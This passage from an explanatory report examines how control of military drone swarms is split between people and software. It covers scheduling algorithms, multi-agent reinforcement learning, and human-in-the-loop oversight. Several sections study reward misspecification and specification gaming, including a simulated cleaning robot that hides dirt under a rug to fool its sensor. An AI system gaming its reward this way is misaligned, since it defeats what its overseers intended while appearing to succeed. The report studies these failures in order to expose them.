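# Learned Control of Military Drone Swarms: What Is Delegated and What Oversight Remains

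## What a drone swarm has to decide, and who can decide it

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned aircraft that coordinate among themselves and that people command as a group. Chinese papers translated into English often call it a "UAV cluster" (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle). Armed forces are buying small, cheap drones in large numbers and want one person to direct many of them. On 19 November 2026 the US Department of War announced progress on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet. One of its aims is to reduce operators' workload (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). When one person directs many aircraft, software has to make most of the decisions that pilots used to make. That software can be hand-written rules, a program that searches for the best plan, or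 a neural network trained by trial and error.

### Why one pilot per drone does not scale

Flying a drone by hand takes training, a steady radio link and often a clear line of sight. Ekechi, Elfouly and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on UAV Control with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that several pilots working side by side find it hard to keep their drones from colliding, and that a single pilot with one controller finds the job harder with each drone added.

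Drones also need people other than pilots. UNIDIR's *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, cites an estimate that it can take up to 168 people to keep one Predator, a large American remotely piloted aircraft, in the air for 24 hours. Small drones presumably need far fewer, but RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence think tank, points out that drivers, engineers and specialists in communications and electronic warfare support each operator in Ukraine. Software that lets one person direct fifty drones reduces the number of pilots needed, but does not by itself reduce the number of people needed to transport, charge and repair the drones.

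Estimates of how many aircraft one person can direct have changed a lot. RUSI mentions a 2007 study that put the ceiling at five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, and says that 100 is possible today. The British Army has reported one person flying six. In January 2026, Chinese state television claimed that one soldier could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones, according to NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*. These figures are hard to compare because they count aircraft without describing the operator's job, which could range from launching 200 drones on preset routes to approving each action of six.

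Steering the whole group by hand, as if it were one object, does not remove the problem. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants moved a swarm through a helper robot, much as a shepherd uses a dog to move a flock. Direct remote control of the helper gave them the most authority but required the most mental effort, because they had to plan paths and keep adjusting the pressure on the group. Some participants proposed a mixture in which software handles routine movements and the operator can take over when the swarm splits.

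### A swarm and a lot of drones

UNIDIR's working definition of a swarm is several robots that coordinate their actions in pursuit of a common goal. Size is a poor way to identify a swarm because experts disagree on the minimum. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets it at three drones in *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), while UNIDIR, citing a 2018 publication of the US National Academies, reports that some experts would accept two and others want at least forty. *Defining the Swarm*, from the NATO-affiliated air power centre JAPCC, suggests that one definition may not serve every purpose, because a feature that matters for one use may be irrelevant to another. The Chinese state-owned manufacturer CETC prefers the term "intelligent cluster combat system", according to Liang (2026) in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian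 sectors*.

Drone light shows are the usual example of a large fleet that is not a swarm. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, all controlled by an external computer, and UNIDIR puts that fleet's decision-making autonomy at zero percent. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also does not count such shows as swarms. Drones that all take orders from one application at once, without exchanging anything with each other, are closer to being a swarm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists excludes these too, but concedes that the line is blurry.

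Most of what armies now call swarming is close to that line. RUSI calls it "Single Operator, Multi-Platform", meaning one person operates many vehicles that cooperate only modestly. The British work has the stated goal of real collaboration. Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, said in September 2026 that the army had spent eight weeks experimenting with an eight-drone test bed. In the same release, a brigadier described true swarms as robots "commanded as collaborative groups".

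Drones on preset paths and drones that work out their own formation can look the same from the ground, and UNIDIR warns that the two are hard to tell apart without knowledge of the algorithms. The useful question about any system is therefore which decisions its software makes.

### The decision layers

A mission involves a hierarchy of decisions, from its purpose down to the angle of a control surface or the speed of a motor. These decisions can be made by a person, a hand-written rule, an optimisation program (software that searches for the plan with the best score) or a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions, produced by training).

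| Layer | What it settles | Who or what can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and limits | What the mission is for; its area, its hours, what it must not do | People set these. Hand-written rules can enforce them, for instance by turning an aircraft back at a boundary. |
| 2. Use of force | Whether to use force at all | A person, at the time or in advance. A rule or a learned policy could hold it technically, which is the core of the dispute over autonomous weapons. |
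| 3. Object or site | Which field to photograph, which vehicle to follow or strike | A person; a rule that works down a written list; an optimisation program or a learned policy that ranks candidates. |
| 4. Task scheduling | Which aircraft does which task, in what order and when | A person, for a handful of aircraft; otherwise any of the three kinds of software. |
| 5. Routes | The path to each task | A person who draws waypoints, a route-planning program or a learned policy. |
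| 6. Spacing and collision avoidance | How far apart the aircraft stay | Usually hand-written rules; also optimisation programs and learned policies. A person copes only with very few aircraft. |
| 7. Steering | Speed, heading and attitude from moment to moment | A pilot, an autopilot with a fixed formula or a learned policy. |

Commanders have traditionally worked in the upper layers, and swarms change the form of their orders. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from an aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but none existed because the drones worked out their paths in flight. UNIDIR reports that the planners had to switch from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box", a limit in space and time within which the software chooses the routes. Software thus took over layer 5, while humans kept control of layer 1.

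Many actual arrangements divide the layers between a person and the swarm. In one that UNIDIR sketches, a person chooses the target and authorises the swarm as a whole to attack, and the swarm selects which drones will act based on parameters such as distance and payload. The person keeps layers 2 and 3 but not layer 4. A trial on Salisbury Plain in June 2026 had a similar division for reconnaissance. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), a soldier at the trial said that the drones flew to a location, and that software he called "pretty simple" then divided the sector among them and sent the images back.

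A learned policy can also control just one layer. In the 2025 study *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, the policy only ranks approaching drones by which the defender should stop first. Other systems steer the defences, and an operator can approve or change the ranking. The operator formally keeps the choice, but in practice the ranking influences it a good deal. Commanders' choices were shaped in a similar way before any software was involved. UNIDIR gives the example of a military analyst who nominates one target for study and drops others, so the commander never sees the rest.

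The two lowest layers, spacing and steering, are the most settled. For spacing, many designs use variants of "boids", a set of rules from computer animation under which each member stays near its neighbours, avoids hitting them and matches their heading. For steering, a common autopilot formula corrects in proportion to the gap between where the aircraft is and where it should be, and to how fast that gap is changing. Neither layer needs learning, though a learned policy can replace either.

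Object recognition is an input to several layers, so the list does not include it separately. If a camera program labels a shape as a truck, that label affects the choice of object (layer 3), the schedule (layer 4) and, if the truck is in the way, the route (layer 5). One false label can therefore lead to harmful decisions in several layers, even if every layer works as designed. In an example from UNIDIR, a person can tell a swarm to go to an area, look for "red things" and form a boundary around them, but only after a programmer has defined what counts as a red thing.

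### Schedulers that do not learn

Most research on learned control of swarms concerns layer 4, task scheduling (also called task allocation), where learned methods compete with methods that are decades old. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic problem. Each pairing of a machine with a task has a cost, and the scheduler must choose the pairings that cover all the tasks at the smallest total cost.

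The simplest scheduler goes through the tasks in order and gives each one to the nearest free aircraft with the right equipment. Suppose survey drones A and B must each photograph one of two fields. A needs 2 minutes to reach the north field and 3 to reach the south field. B needs 4 and 9 minutes, respectively. The scheduler gives the north field to A, which leaves the south field to B, for a total of 11 minutes of flying. Sending A south and B north would take 7 minutes.

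An exact solver represents each possible pairing of aircraft and task as a yes-or-no variable and searches the combinations systematically until it finds a plan that is provably the best for the costs it was given. A computer can solve simple pairing problems quickly, even with hundreds of aircraft. The problem becomes harder when tasks have deadlines, must follow one another or need two aircraft at once. Ten tasks can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and although a solver skips most of them, it may still not finish before the situation has changed. Genetic algorithms are faster but don't guarantee the best plan. They keep a population of candidate plans, combine and alter the good ones, and stop when they have a decent one. Particle swarm optimisation belongs to the same family of search methods, and the "swarm" in its name does not refer to drones.

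In an auction, each aircraft computes a bid for a task from its own position and load, and the best bid wins. In the example of the two fields, an auction that sells one field at a time also ends at 11 minutes, because A wins the north field first. Auctions are useful because no single computer needs all the information, and each task goes to one winner even if the aircraft have somewhat different pictures of the situation. But every bid has to reach the auctioneer, which is a problem where radio links fail. In consensus methods, the aircraft first exchange data until their pictures agree. Nguyen and colleagues note that this works with many shapes of network but takes time and can require a lot of data. The consensus-based bundle algorithm combines the two approaches. Each aircraft bids on a bundle of tasks, passes the best bids it has received or made to its neighbours, and drops any task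 on which it has been beaten, until all the lists match.

All of these methods work from costs and rules that a person wrote down, and an engineer can trace why a given aircraft got a given task. They are weakest when the situation changes fast and many constraints interact. The main argument for learned schedulers is that a trained network has done most of its computing before take-off and can assign tasks almost at once. The choice of method to compare against therefore matters a great deal in any test, because a learned scheduler that beats the nearest-aircraft rule may still do no better than an exact solver would in a second.

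### Reinforcement learning, and what "AI drone" usually means

A policy is a rule that maps what an aircraft observes to what it does next. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

A small drone can learn to reach a charging pad in a greenhouse whose floor is divided into squares. It moves one square at a time, gaining 10 points for reaching the pad and losing 1 point per move. Its first moves are random. After each attempt, the training program raises its estimate of the moves that led to high totals and lowers its estimate of the others. From three moves away, the direct path earns 7 points and a wandering path of eight moves earns 2, so after enough attempts the drone takes the direct path. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the move to make from each square. For a small greenhouse, the policy fits in a table. With camera images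 or dozens of aircraft, the table would be impossibly large, so a neural network replaces it, and the method is then called deep reinforcement learning.

The points are the reward, and training responds only to them. If the designer had given 10 points for every touchdown and let the exercise run on, the best policy would have been to land, hop up and land again, even though nobody wants a drone to do this. Scheduling for a swarm raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, since someone has to assign values to a finished task, a lost aircraft and a minute's delay before training can begin. Multi-agent reinforcement learning adds another complication because several aircraft learn at once, and each one's surroundings include the others, whose behaviour keeps changing. The formal model is a many-agent version of the Markov decision process.

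Learned image recognition identifies objects but does not choose actions. A training program shows a network many labelled pictures and corrects the labels it gives. The finished network takes in an image and outputs a label and a position, such as "vehicle, upper left". In the news, "AI drone" usually means a drone with this kind of recognition. RUSI traces the technology to compact commercial cameras of the mid-2000s that could recognise objects, to a 2015 recognition program called YOLO that more than doubled the speed of detection, and to small computers that could run such programs on board. The 117 Ukrainian drones that struck Russian bombers in Operation Spiderweb in 2025 used machine vision and autopilot software, and RUSI calls them partially autonomous. A drone with learned recognition can still follow hand-written rules or a person's orders at all seven layers.

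Press reports seldom give enough detail to tell which layers of a swarm's control are learned. The Chinese television report on the 200 drones described long offline training with simulators and real flights, and aircraft that divided tasks by "autonomous negotiation". Training in simulators is consistent with reinforcement learning, and the negotiation could be an ordinary auction algorithm. The report does not identify which layer, if any, a learned policy controlled.

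### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Human Rights Watch applied both terms to weapons in 2012 and used a third, out of the loop, for robots that select targets and use force with no human input. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches the three terms to categories in American policy, where the approval may cover a specific group of targets as well as an individual one. In the law article *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) grants that the "loop" phrasing is appealing because it describes the relation between people and automated processes in simple terms.

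Critics also object to this simplicity. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace the loop back to early work on remotely supervised robots, where a person could sit in a real circuit that carried signals from sensors to a controller and instructions back to motors. They argue that most decision systems have no such circuit, so "human in the loop" reassures people without telling them what the human does. Their examples are mostly civilian, and a remotely commanded drone does have one, so the historical part of their objection has less force here. Their point about false reassurance still applies well. Human Rights Watch had already counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in emergency work, emphasizes what operators can see, contest and override.

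If each of 50 drones sends one approval request every five minutes, the operator gets ten requests a minute and has six seconds for each, with no time for anything else. The system still has a human in the loop by definition, but the operator may not be deciding anything.

Both terms are more precise when applied to one layer at a time. The same swarm can require human approval for each use of force, run its schedule while an operator watches, and keep its spacing without supervision. The description "human in the loop" is then true of layer 2 but false of layer 6. Without a specified layer, a claim about human control is too vague to check.

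### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about who controls each layer comes in several kinds, which differ in what they can show. Mathematical proofs can establish what a training method will converge to, under assumptions that real missions may break. Simulations allow thousands of comparisons between schedulers, but only in a world the researchers built. A flight trial shows that something works on real aircraft, usually a few of them in friendly conditions. Combat reports cover the conditions that matter most, but they come largely from parties with a reason to exaggerate or keep quiet. Experiments on operators measure what people notice and how fast they respond. Stress tests can find failures but cannot prove there are none. Formal verification can prove a stated property if the model of the aircraft is right. Official documents record what governments require or promise, which can differ from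 what their forces do.

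## The mathematics of learned task scheduling

Before a policy can learn task scheduling (layer 4), a person has to choose the score used to compare schedules. An example small enough to solve by hand shows how much this choice matters.

### Three drones and three sites

Three reconnaissance drones, A, B and C, must each photograph a different one of three sites. A needs 4 minutes to reach site 1, 5 to reach site 2 and 9 to reach site 3. B needs 3, 8 and 10 minutes, and C needs 6, 7 and 10. There are six possible schedules ("A2" means drone A flies to site 2).

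| Schedule | Total flying time (minutes) | Last arrival (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A1, B2, C3 | 22 | 10 |
| A1, B3, C2 | 21 | 10 |
| A2, B1, C3 | 18 | 10 |
| A2, B3, C1 | 21 | 10 |
| A3, B1, C2 | 19 | 9 |
| A3, B2, C1 | 23 | 9 |

The best schedule for saving battery is A2, B1, C3, which takes 18 minutes of flying in total, with the last drone arriving after 10 minutes. The best schedule for getting all three photographs as early as possible is A3, B1, C2, which takes 19 minutes of flying in total, with the last drone arriving after 9 minutes. One other schedule also finishes in 9 minutes, but it takes four more minutes of flying.

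A designer can combine the two aims by multiplying the last arrival time by a weight and adding it to the total. Any weight above 1 makes A3, B1, C2 the better schedule. The weight sets how many minutes of flying a minute of waiting is worth. A commander might expect to decide this, but with a learned scheduler the designer has already chosen the weight.

### A limit that the reward omits

Suppose that C's route to site 3 crosses an area that the commander wants the drones to avoid, and that the reward is minus the total flying time. Training then favours A2, B1, C3, and C crosses the area on every mission even though nothing has malfunctioned. This is reward misspecification, which means that the reward that training maximises differs from what people want, and the difference changes which behaviour scores best. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the problem as normal.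 In its model, the designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the machine always optimises a stand-in, called a proxy.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and a machine whose reward covers only some of them. The paper proves that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can give up a little of it to gain a little of something the reward counts. A second theorem gives conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

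If C's shortest route had avoided the area, leaving the area out of the reward would not have changed the schedule. A designer can therefore test a faulty reward in a hundred scenarios and see no problem as long as none of those scenarios has a faster schedule that breaks the omitted limit.

A penalty for crossing the area would fix this only if it were large enough. If each crossing adds *p* minutes to the score, A2, B1, C3 scores 18 + *p*, and A3, B1, C2, which keeps C out of the area, is better only if *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of half a minute, an auditor would find the commander's limit in the code, but C would still cross every time.

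The right penalty also depends on conditions such as wind. Suppose a headwind raises A's time to site 3 from 9 minutes to 15. The best schedule that avoids the area now takes 21 minutes, three more than the schedule that crosses it. A penalty fixed at 2 would therefore keep the drones out of the area in calm weather but not in this headwind.

With a penalty, the policy breaks the limit whenever the time saved outweighs the penalty. A hard limit removes that option. In reinforcement learning, designers can impose one by action masking, in which software deletes the forbidden actions before the policy picks one. *Integrated Communication and Control for Energy-Efficient UAV Swarms* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses masking to enforce hard constraints on a simulated swarm that provides radio coverage. A ban on sending C to site 3 holds in any wind. But the scheduler picks the site and a route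 planner in layer 5 picks the path, so somebody must work out in advance which pairings of drone and site lead through the area. And if C were the only drone able to reach site 3, a ban would leave the site unphotographed.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a penalty and worked out what a hard limit would guarantee. A simulated robot moves on a grid of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug, and its reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts squares that do not look dirty. After 500 practice runs, the trained policy scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor but delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then added a penalty for hiding dirt and for finishing with dirt in hand, and trained a new policy for 800 runs. It also scored 23, hid nothing and delivered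 two of the four patches.

The repair was incomplete, because the robot was still holding a third patch when time ran out. The penalty may not explain all of the improvement either. Recorded examples of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch, and in an earlier version the robot began to return to its old behaviour once those examples dropped out of memory. Osei's proof is more solid. In this grid, the gain in sensor score always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalised acts. If software stopped the robot after *K* such acts, the dirt delivered could fall short of the gain in score by at most *K* on every run. A penalty makes those acts rarer on average but does not limit their number. Osei did not train the capped version, and the proof depends on knowing every way to cheat, which is feasible in a world of 25 squares.

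Training is slow when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so designers add rewards along the way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight reward for an intermediate step can make stopping there the best-scoring policy. Suppose a finished survey earns 100 points and takes 30 minutes with the return flight, or about 3.3 points a minute. If the designer adds 5 points for every minute in position at the edge of the site, the best policy is to hover there and never start the survey. A safer method adds points for progress and subtracts them for retreat, so that flying in circles earns nothing extra. Osei's robot was trained with rewards of this kind, which a 1999 proof shows do not change the best policy.

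Designers can correct an omission from a reward once they think of it. Sun and colleagues reasoned that a reward for total data rate would draw their drones towards users with clear reception, and that users behind buildings would get little data. They therefore multiply the total rate by a fairness index between 0 and 1, and divide by the energy used. With two users, data rates of 9 and 1 have an index of 0.61, so the total of 10 counts as 6.1. Rates of 5 and 4 have an index of 0.99, so the smaller total of 9 counts as 8.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favour having a person revise the reward at intervals as the world changes. For a drone scheduler, this means people must keep checking what the drones do after delivery, and someone must have the authority to change the weights.

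### Easy for a solver, hard in the field

The three-drone problem can be solved without learning. A solver can check all six schedules, and it can also prove that it has found the best one. The proof assigns 3 minutes to site 1, 5 to site 2, 9 to site 3, 1 to drone C and 0 to drones A and B. Every flying time in the example is at least the sum of the values for its site and drone. For instance, C's flight to site 2 takes 7 minutes, and its values sum to 5 + 1 = 6. Each schedule uses every site and every drone once, so its total flying time is at least 3 + 5 + 9 + 1 = 18 minutes. The schedule A2, B1, C3 takes exactly 18, so it is optimal.

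The Hungarian method, published in 1955, solves problems of this type exactly. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) ran it on an ordinary computer of the time, pairing tens of robots with tens of tasks in under a millisecond and 300 with 300 in under a second. They also describe auctions that reach the same optimum by letting prices rise until no two robots choose the same task, unlike the sale of one field at a time in the earlier two-drone example. Minimising the time of the last arrival is also easy. The solver sets a deadline, removes every flight that would take longer and checks whether a full pairing remains.

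Real missions have features that break this structure. One is that a drone may have to visit several sites in sequence. Its arrival time at a site then depends on where it went before, so a fixed table of flying times no longer describes the problem. If three drones must photograph ten sites between them, in any order, there are about 240 million schedules. That number alone does not make the problem hard, since the Hungarian method copes with the 3.6 million ways to pair ten drones with ten sites. Gerkey and Matarić class scheduling of this kind as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Many-to-Many Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery* (2026) still gives the same classification.

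Time windows make scheduling harder. In *MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent must arrive within a set period to start a task, carry the right equipment, and return to its depot by a given time. The objective is to complete as many tasks as possible. This counts all tasks equally, so a scheduler short of time will tend to drop the remote ones. If a remote site matters more than the others, a person has to give it more weight.

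What counts as "completed" is also a choice. *CC-OPI* (2026) studies drones that bring food and medicine to people trapped after a disaster, with a hard deadline for each delivery. A delivery counts if the drone arrives by the deadline, even if the handover finishes later. That may be reasonable for food but not for medicine needed by a certain minute. The drones also have limited communication, and a drone that arrives after another has started the same task has to abandon it.

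Some tasks need several aircraft at once. *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering* (2026) gives each possible team its own cost, which can include travel, energy and the time that early arrivals spend waiting for the others. A team's value is not the sum of its members' values, because a team without a sensor that the task requires is worth nothing. Twenty drones can form 1,140 different teams of three, and choosing the best teams is NP-hard even when it is done only once.

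When drones are lost or new tasks appear in mid-flight, the scheduler must start again. If B fails after launch, A and C must cover three sites, so the scheduler must choose the order of visits as well as pair drones with sites. When tasks appear one at a time and a drone cannot switch once assigned, the rule "send the fittest free robot" always achieves at least a third of the benefit possible with perfect foresight. Gerkey and Matarić report that no scheduler can guarantee more without a model of which tasks are coming.

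Learning might help with that last condition, because a policy trained on thousands of missions can pick up patterns in how tasks arrive. The idea predates deep learning. In the 1990s, a robot system called L-ALLIANCE learned its assignment rule from experience. When well trained, it could beat the simple rule, but it was not guaranteed to find the best result.

### The formal model

Partial information changes the problem more than any of these. In *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026), drones map unknown terrain. Each drone sees only part of it and must track what the others have covered, and the mission ends early if any drone's battery runs out. The usual model for such cases is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state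 and the actions taken in it.

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets out the model, which runs in a cycle:

1. The world is in a state *s*. For the three drones, the state includes their positions and batteries, the wind, and which sites they have already photographed.
2. Each drone receives an observation, such as its own position and whatever its camera shows. No drone sees the whole state.
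3. Each drone chooses an action by its own policy, using the history of its own observations and actions. The three choices together are the joint action **a**.
4. The world moves to a new state *s′* with probability *T*(*s*, **a**, *s′*).
5. The team receives a single shared reward, *R*(*s*, **a**).
6. The cycle repeats until the mission ends.

The history in step 3 matters because a drone that saw smoke over site 2 two minutes ago should still consider that smoke after turning away. Amato warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

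Training maximises the expected total of the rewards, usually with a discount. Nguyen and colleagues write the return as *G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If γ is 0.9 per minute, a photograph worth 10 points counts for 8.1 in minute 3 and 3.9 in minute 10. The schedule A2, B1, C3 then earns 18.5 points and A3, B1, C2 earns 17.7. Discounting thus favours two early photographs over a prompt finish, and is another judgement about the mission that people make when they set up the training.

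*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), which republished a result from 2000, showed how hard this model is to solve exactly. If one planner sees the whole state, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. If the planner sees only part of it, the problem is much harder (PSPACE-complete). With two or more agents, each with its own partial view, it is NEXP-complete. This class provably contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time. Intuitively, having several agents makes the problem harder because agent A's best choice depends on what agent B will do, which depends on what B has seen, which A does not know.

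Suppose each drone in a team of three has three actions and two possible observations, and the mission lasts four steps. By Amato's formula, each drone has 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible policies, and the team has about 8 × 10²². A fifth step raises the team's number to about 6 × 10⁴⁵.

The complexity result covers exact solutions in the worst case, and some special cases are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is NP-complete when no agent's actions affect what the others experience or see and the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state. Drones that survey separate sectors may come close to meeting these conditions, but drones that compete for the same tasks do not. Learning doesn't get around that result, since it gives up exactness and looks for a policy that is good enough.

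### Training together, flying apart

The standard way to train such a team is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant approach to cooperative multi-agent learning. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning program has access to every drone's observations and actions, and often to the true state. Once deployed, each drone acts only on its own observations. The term is loose. Amato knows of no formal definition and applies it to any method that trains with information the agents will lack in operation.

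One alternative is for a single computer to choose every drone's action during the mission, but ten drones with five options each have about 9.8 million joint actions, and the computer would need a constant link to every drone. The other is for each drone to learn entirely on its own, but then nothing would offset the constant change in the others' behaviour. In *Learning to Lead Themselves*, Kamthan (2025) trains simulated agents to spread out over separate targets, much as the three drones must, and lists this instability among the main difficulties of multi-agent learning, along with the growth in joint actions and the problem of crediting each agent for the team's result.

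"Decentralised" here describes where the software gets its information, and a person can still set the area, approve the use of force or call the aircraft back. But the method limits what a supervisor can find out, because any component that scored the whole team's choices during training stays on the training computer. A supervisor who wants to know in flight why C went to site 3 can get at most C's own observations and the output of its network. Each policy has also adapted to the others it trained with, so replacing the software on one drone, or adding another maker's aircraft, may disrupt coordination even if each policy works well in its own team.

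### Which drone earned the reward

A shared reward doesn't show which drone deserves the credit. Suppose the team receives 10 points for each site photographed, loses a point per minute of flying and loses 2 points if C crosses the area. Sending A to site 2, B to site 1 and C to site 3 earns 30 − 18 − 2 = 10 points. If B flies to site 2 instead, where A is already heading, the score falls to −5. All three drones receive that score, although A and C chose as before. Identifying B's choice as the cause is an example of the credit-assignment problem. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the solutions into explicit methods, which calculate each agent's contribution, and implicit methods, which split the team's value into individual parts.

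Many explicit methods use a central critic, a network that estimates during training how well the team will do from a given situation. An influential design called COMA uses the critic to estimate what the team would have scored if one drone had acted differently while the others did the same. Suppose A is heading for site 2 and B for site 1, and C's policy picks site 3 half the time and sites 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each. The team scores 10 if C takes site 3, 6 if C takes site 1 and 5 if C takes site 2, because a second visit to a site adds nothing. The average score, weighted by how often C picks each site, is 7.75. Choosing site 3 therefore gets a credit of 10 − 7.75 = 2.25, and training makes that choice more likely.

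The single figure of 2.25 combines credit for conflicting objectives. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates credit separately for each objective, which gives C's choice +3.25 for photographs and time and −1 for the crossing. An engineer who saw both numbers would know that training was rewarding C for entering an area the commander wanted avoided.

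Training also reinforces the wrong schedule. With a penalty of 2, the best schedule is A3, B1, C2, which scores 11. But if the team has settled on A2, B1, C3, no drone can improve the score by changing course alone. If only A switches, to site 3, the score falls to −4, and if only C switches, to site 2, it falls to 5. A and C have to switch together, and a method that varies one drone's action at a time rewards neither for switching. C would gain by switching alone only if the penalty exceeded 6 points, and it would then go to site 1, which B already covers, leaving site 3 unvisited. A penalty above one minute therefore changes which schedule is best, but a much larger one may be necessary to change what a trained team does. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment* addresses the weakness of varying one action at a time by also giving credit for joint actions and for the actions of closely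 linked groups.

Implicit methods learn a separate value for each drone's options and combine these into a team value during training. VDN, the simplest, adds them. QMIX allows any combination in which raising an individual value never lowers the team's value. Both are designed to satisfy a property called Individual-Global-Max, which means that if each drone picks its own highest-valued option, together they take the joint action with the highest team value. The drones can therefore choose without consulting one another in flight.

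Neither a sum nor QMIX can correctly represent the scores in the three-drone example. A should prefer site 2 if C goes to site 3 (10 points to −4), but site 3 if C goes to site 2 (11 points to 5). Under either method, A's ranking of its options cannot change with C's choice. Both methods may still happen to find the best schedule. Amato notes more generally that QMIX's factorisation should fail when one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment, which is common when drones divide up sites. Drones can reduce the problem by choosing in turn or exchanging messages, as long as the radio works.

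A later method, QPLEX, can in principle represent every team value that has the Individual-Global-Max property. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that it can still settle on inferior joint actions. The paper also gives cases in which training a weighted version of QMIX cannot settle on the best joint action, whatever the weight.

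Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared central critics with separate critics for each agent, in theory and in experiments, and found that neither is better in every respect. Amato considers it incorrect for a critic to score actions using the true state in place of the agents' histories, which is a common shortcut. The drones never see the true state, so such a critic can reward a choice that seems sensible only with information they lack.

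### What training guarantees

The theorems about training give only narrow guarantees. Amato reports that a central critic with decentralised policies converges to a local optimum, under assumptions about exploration, learning rate and the form of the networks. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves. The crossing schedule with a penalty of 2 is one, so training can converge as the theorem describes and still produce a team that sends C through the area.

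Guarantees for methods with penalties have a similar gap. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that its form of Q-learning (a method that learns a value for each action) converges for any fixed penalty multiplier of zero or more. The proof therefore covers multipliers that are far too small, including zero, which means no penalty. It also proves convergence for a procedure that adjusts the multiplier during training, which removes some of the guesswork in choosing one. Such procedures normally limit violations only on average, so every drone could still violate the constraint in a particular mission.

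Under the Individual-Global-Max property, as *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) states it, the drones' separate choices together form the joint action with the highest learned team value. If that learned value is wrong and a bad plan scores highest, the drones will still coordinate perfectly on that plan.

All of these results also apply only to the modeled environment. If the simulator has no headwinds, a commander cannot infer from a convergence proof how a policy will perform in wind, and only measurement can show that.

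A trained policy also doesn't prove that its schedule is optimal, as the exact solver did. People can supply part of that proof, because the price argument works for any schedule, however it was produced. If a policy proposes A3, B1, C2, which totals 19 minutes, the prices show that this is within a minute of the best possible total, without anyone inspecting the network. Comparable bounds exist for sequences and joint tasks, but they are often looser and may leave considerable doubt about how close a schedule is to the best one. The check also misses anything the objective omits. Prices calculated from flying times alone would show the 18-minute schedule to be optimal, even though it sends C through the area.

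## Simulation studies of learned schedulers

Almost all measurements of learned schedulers come from simulation, and most studies follow the same procedure. A program generates random missions by scattering tasks over a map, and a policy trains on them until its score stops improving. The researchers then freeze the policy and compare it with other schedulers on the same set of new missions from that generator. They usually compare completion time, or makespan, which is the time until the last drone has finished its work or returned home.

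### Policies that pick tasks

In *Distributed Task Allocation Algorithm for Heterogeneous UAVs Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper from China's Air Force Engineering University, the policy controls only layer 4, task scheduling. Teams of nine or fifteen drones with different skills, such as reconnaissance, radio relay and delivery, must complete 20 tasks. A task that needs several skills cannot start until a suitable group has gathered. Whenever a drone finishes a task, the policy picks its next one or sends it home, and the drone broadcasts the choice to the others. A mask stops the policy from choosing tasks that are complete or under way. In the simulator, the drones move at a constant speed over a flat map, and their batteries never run out.

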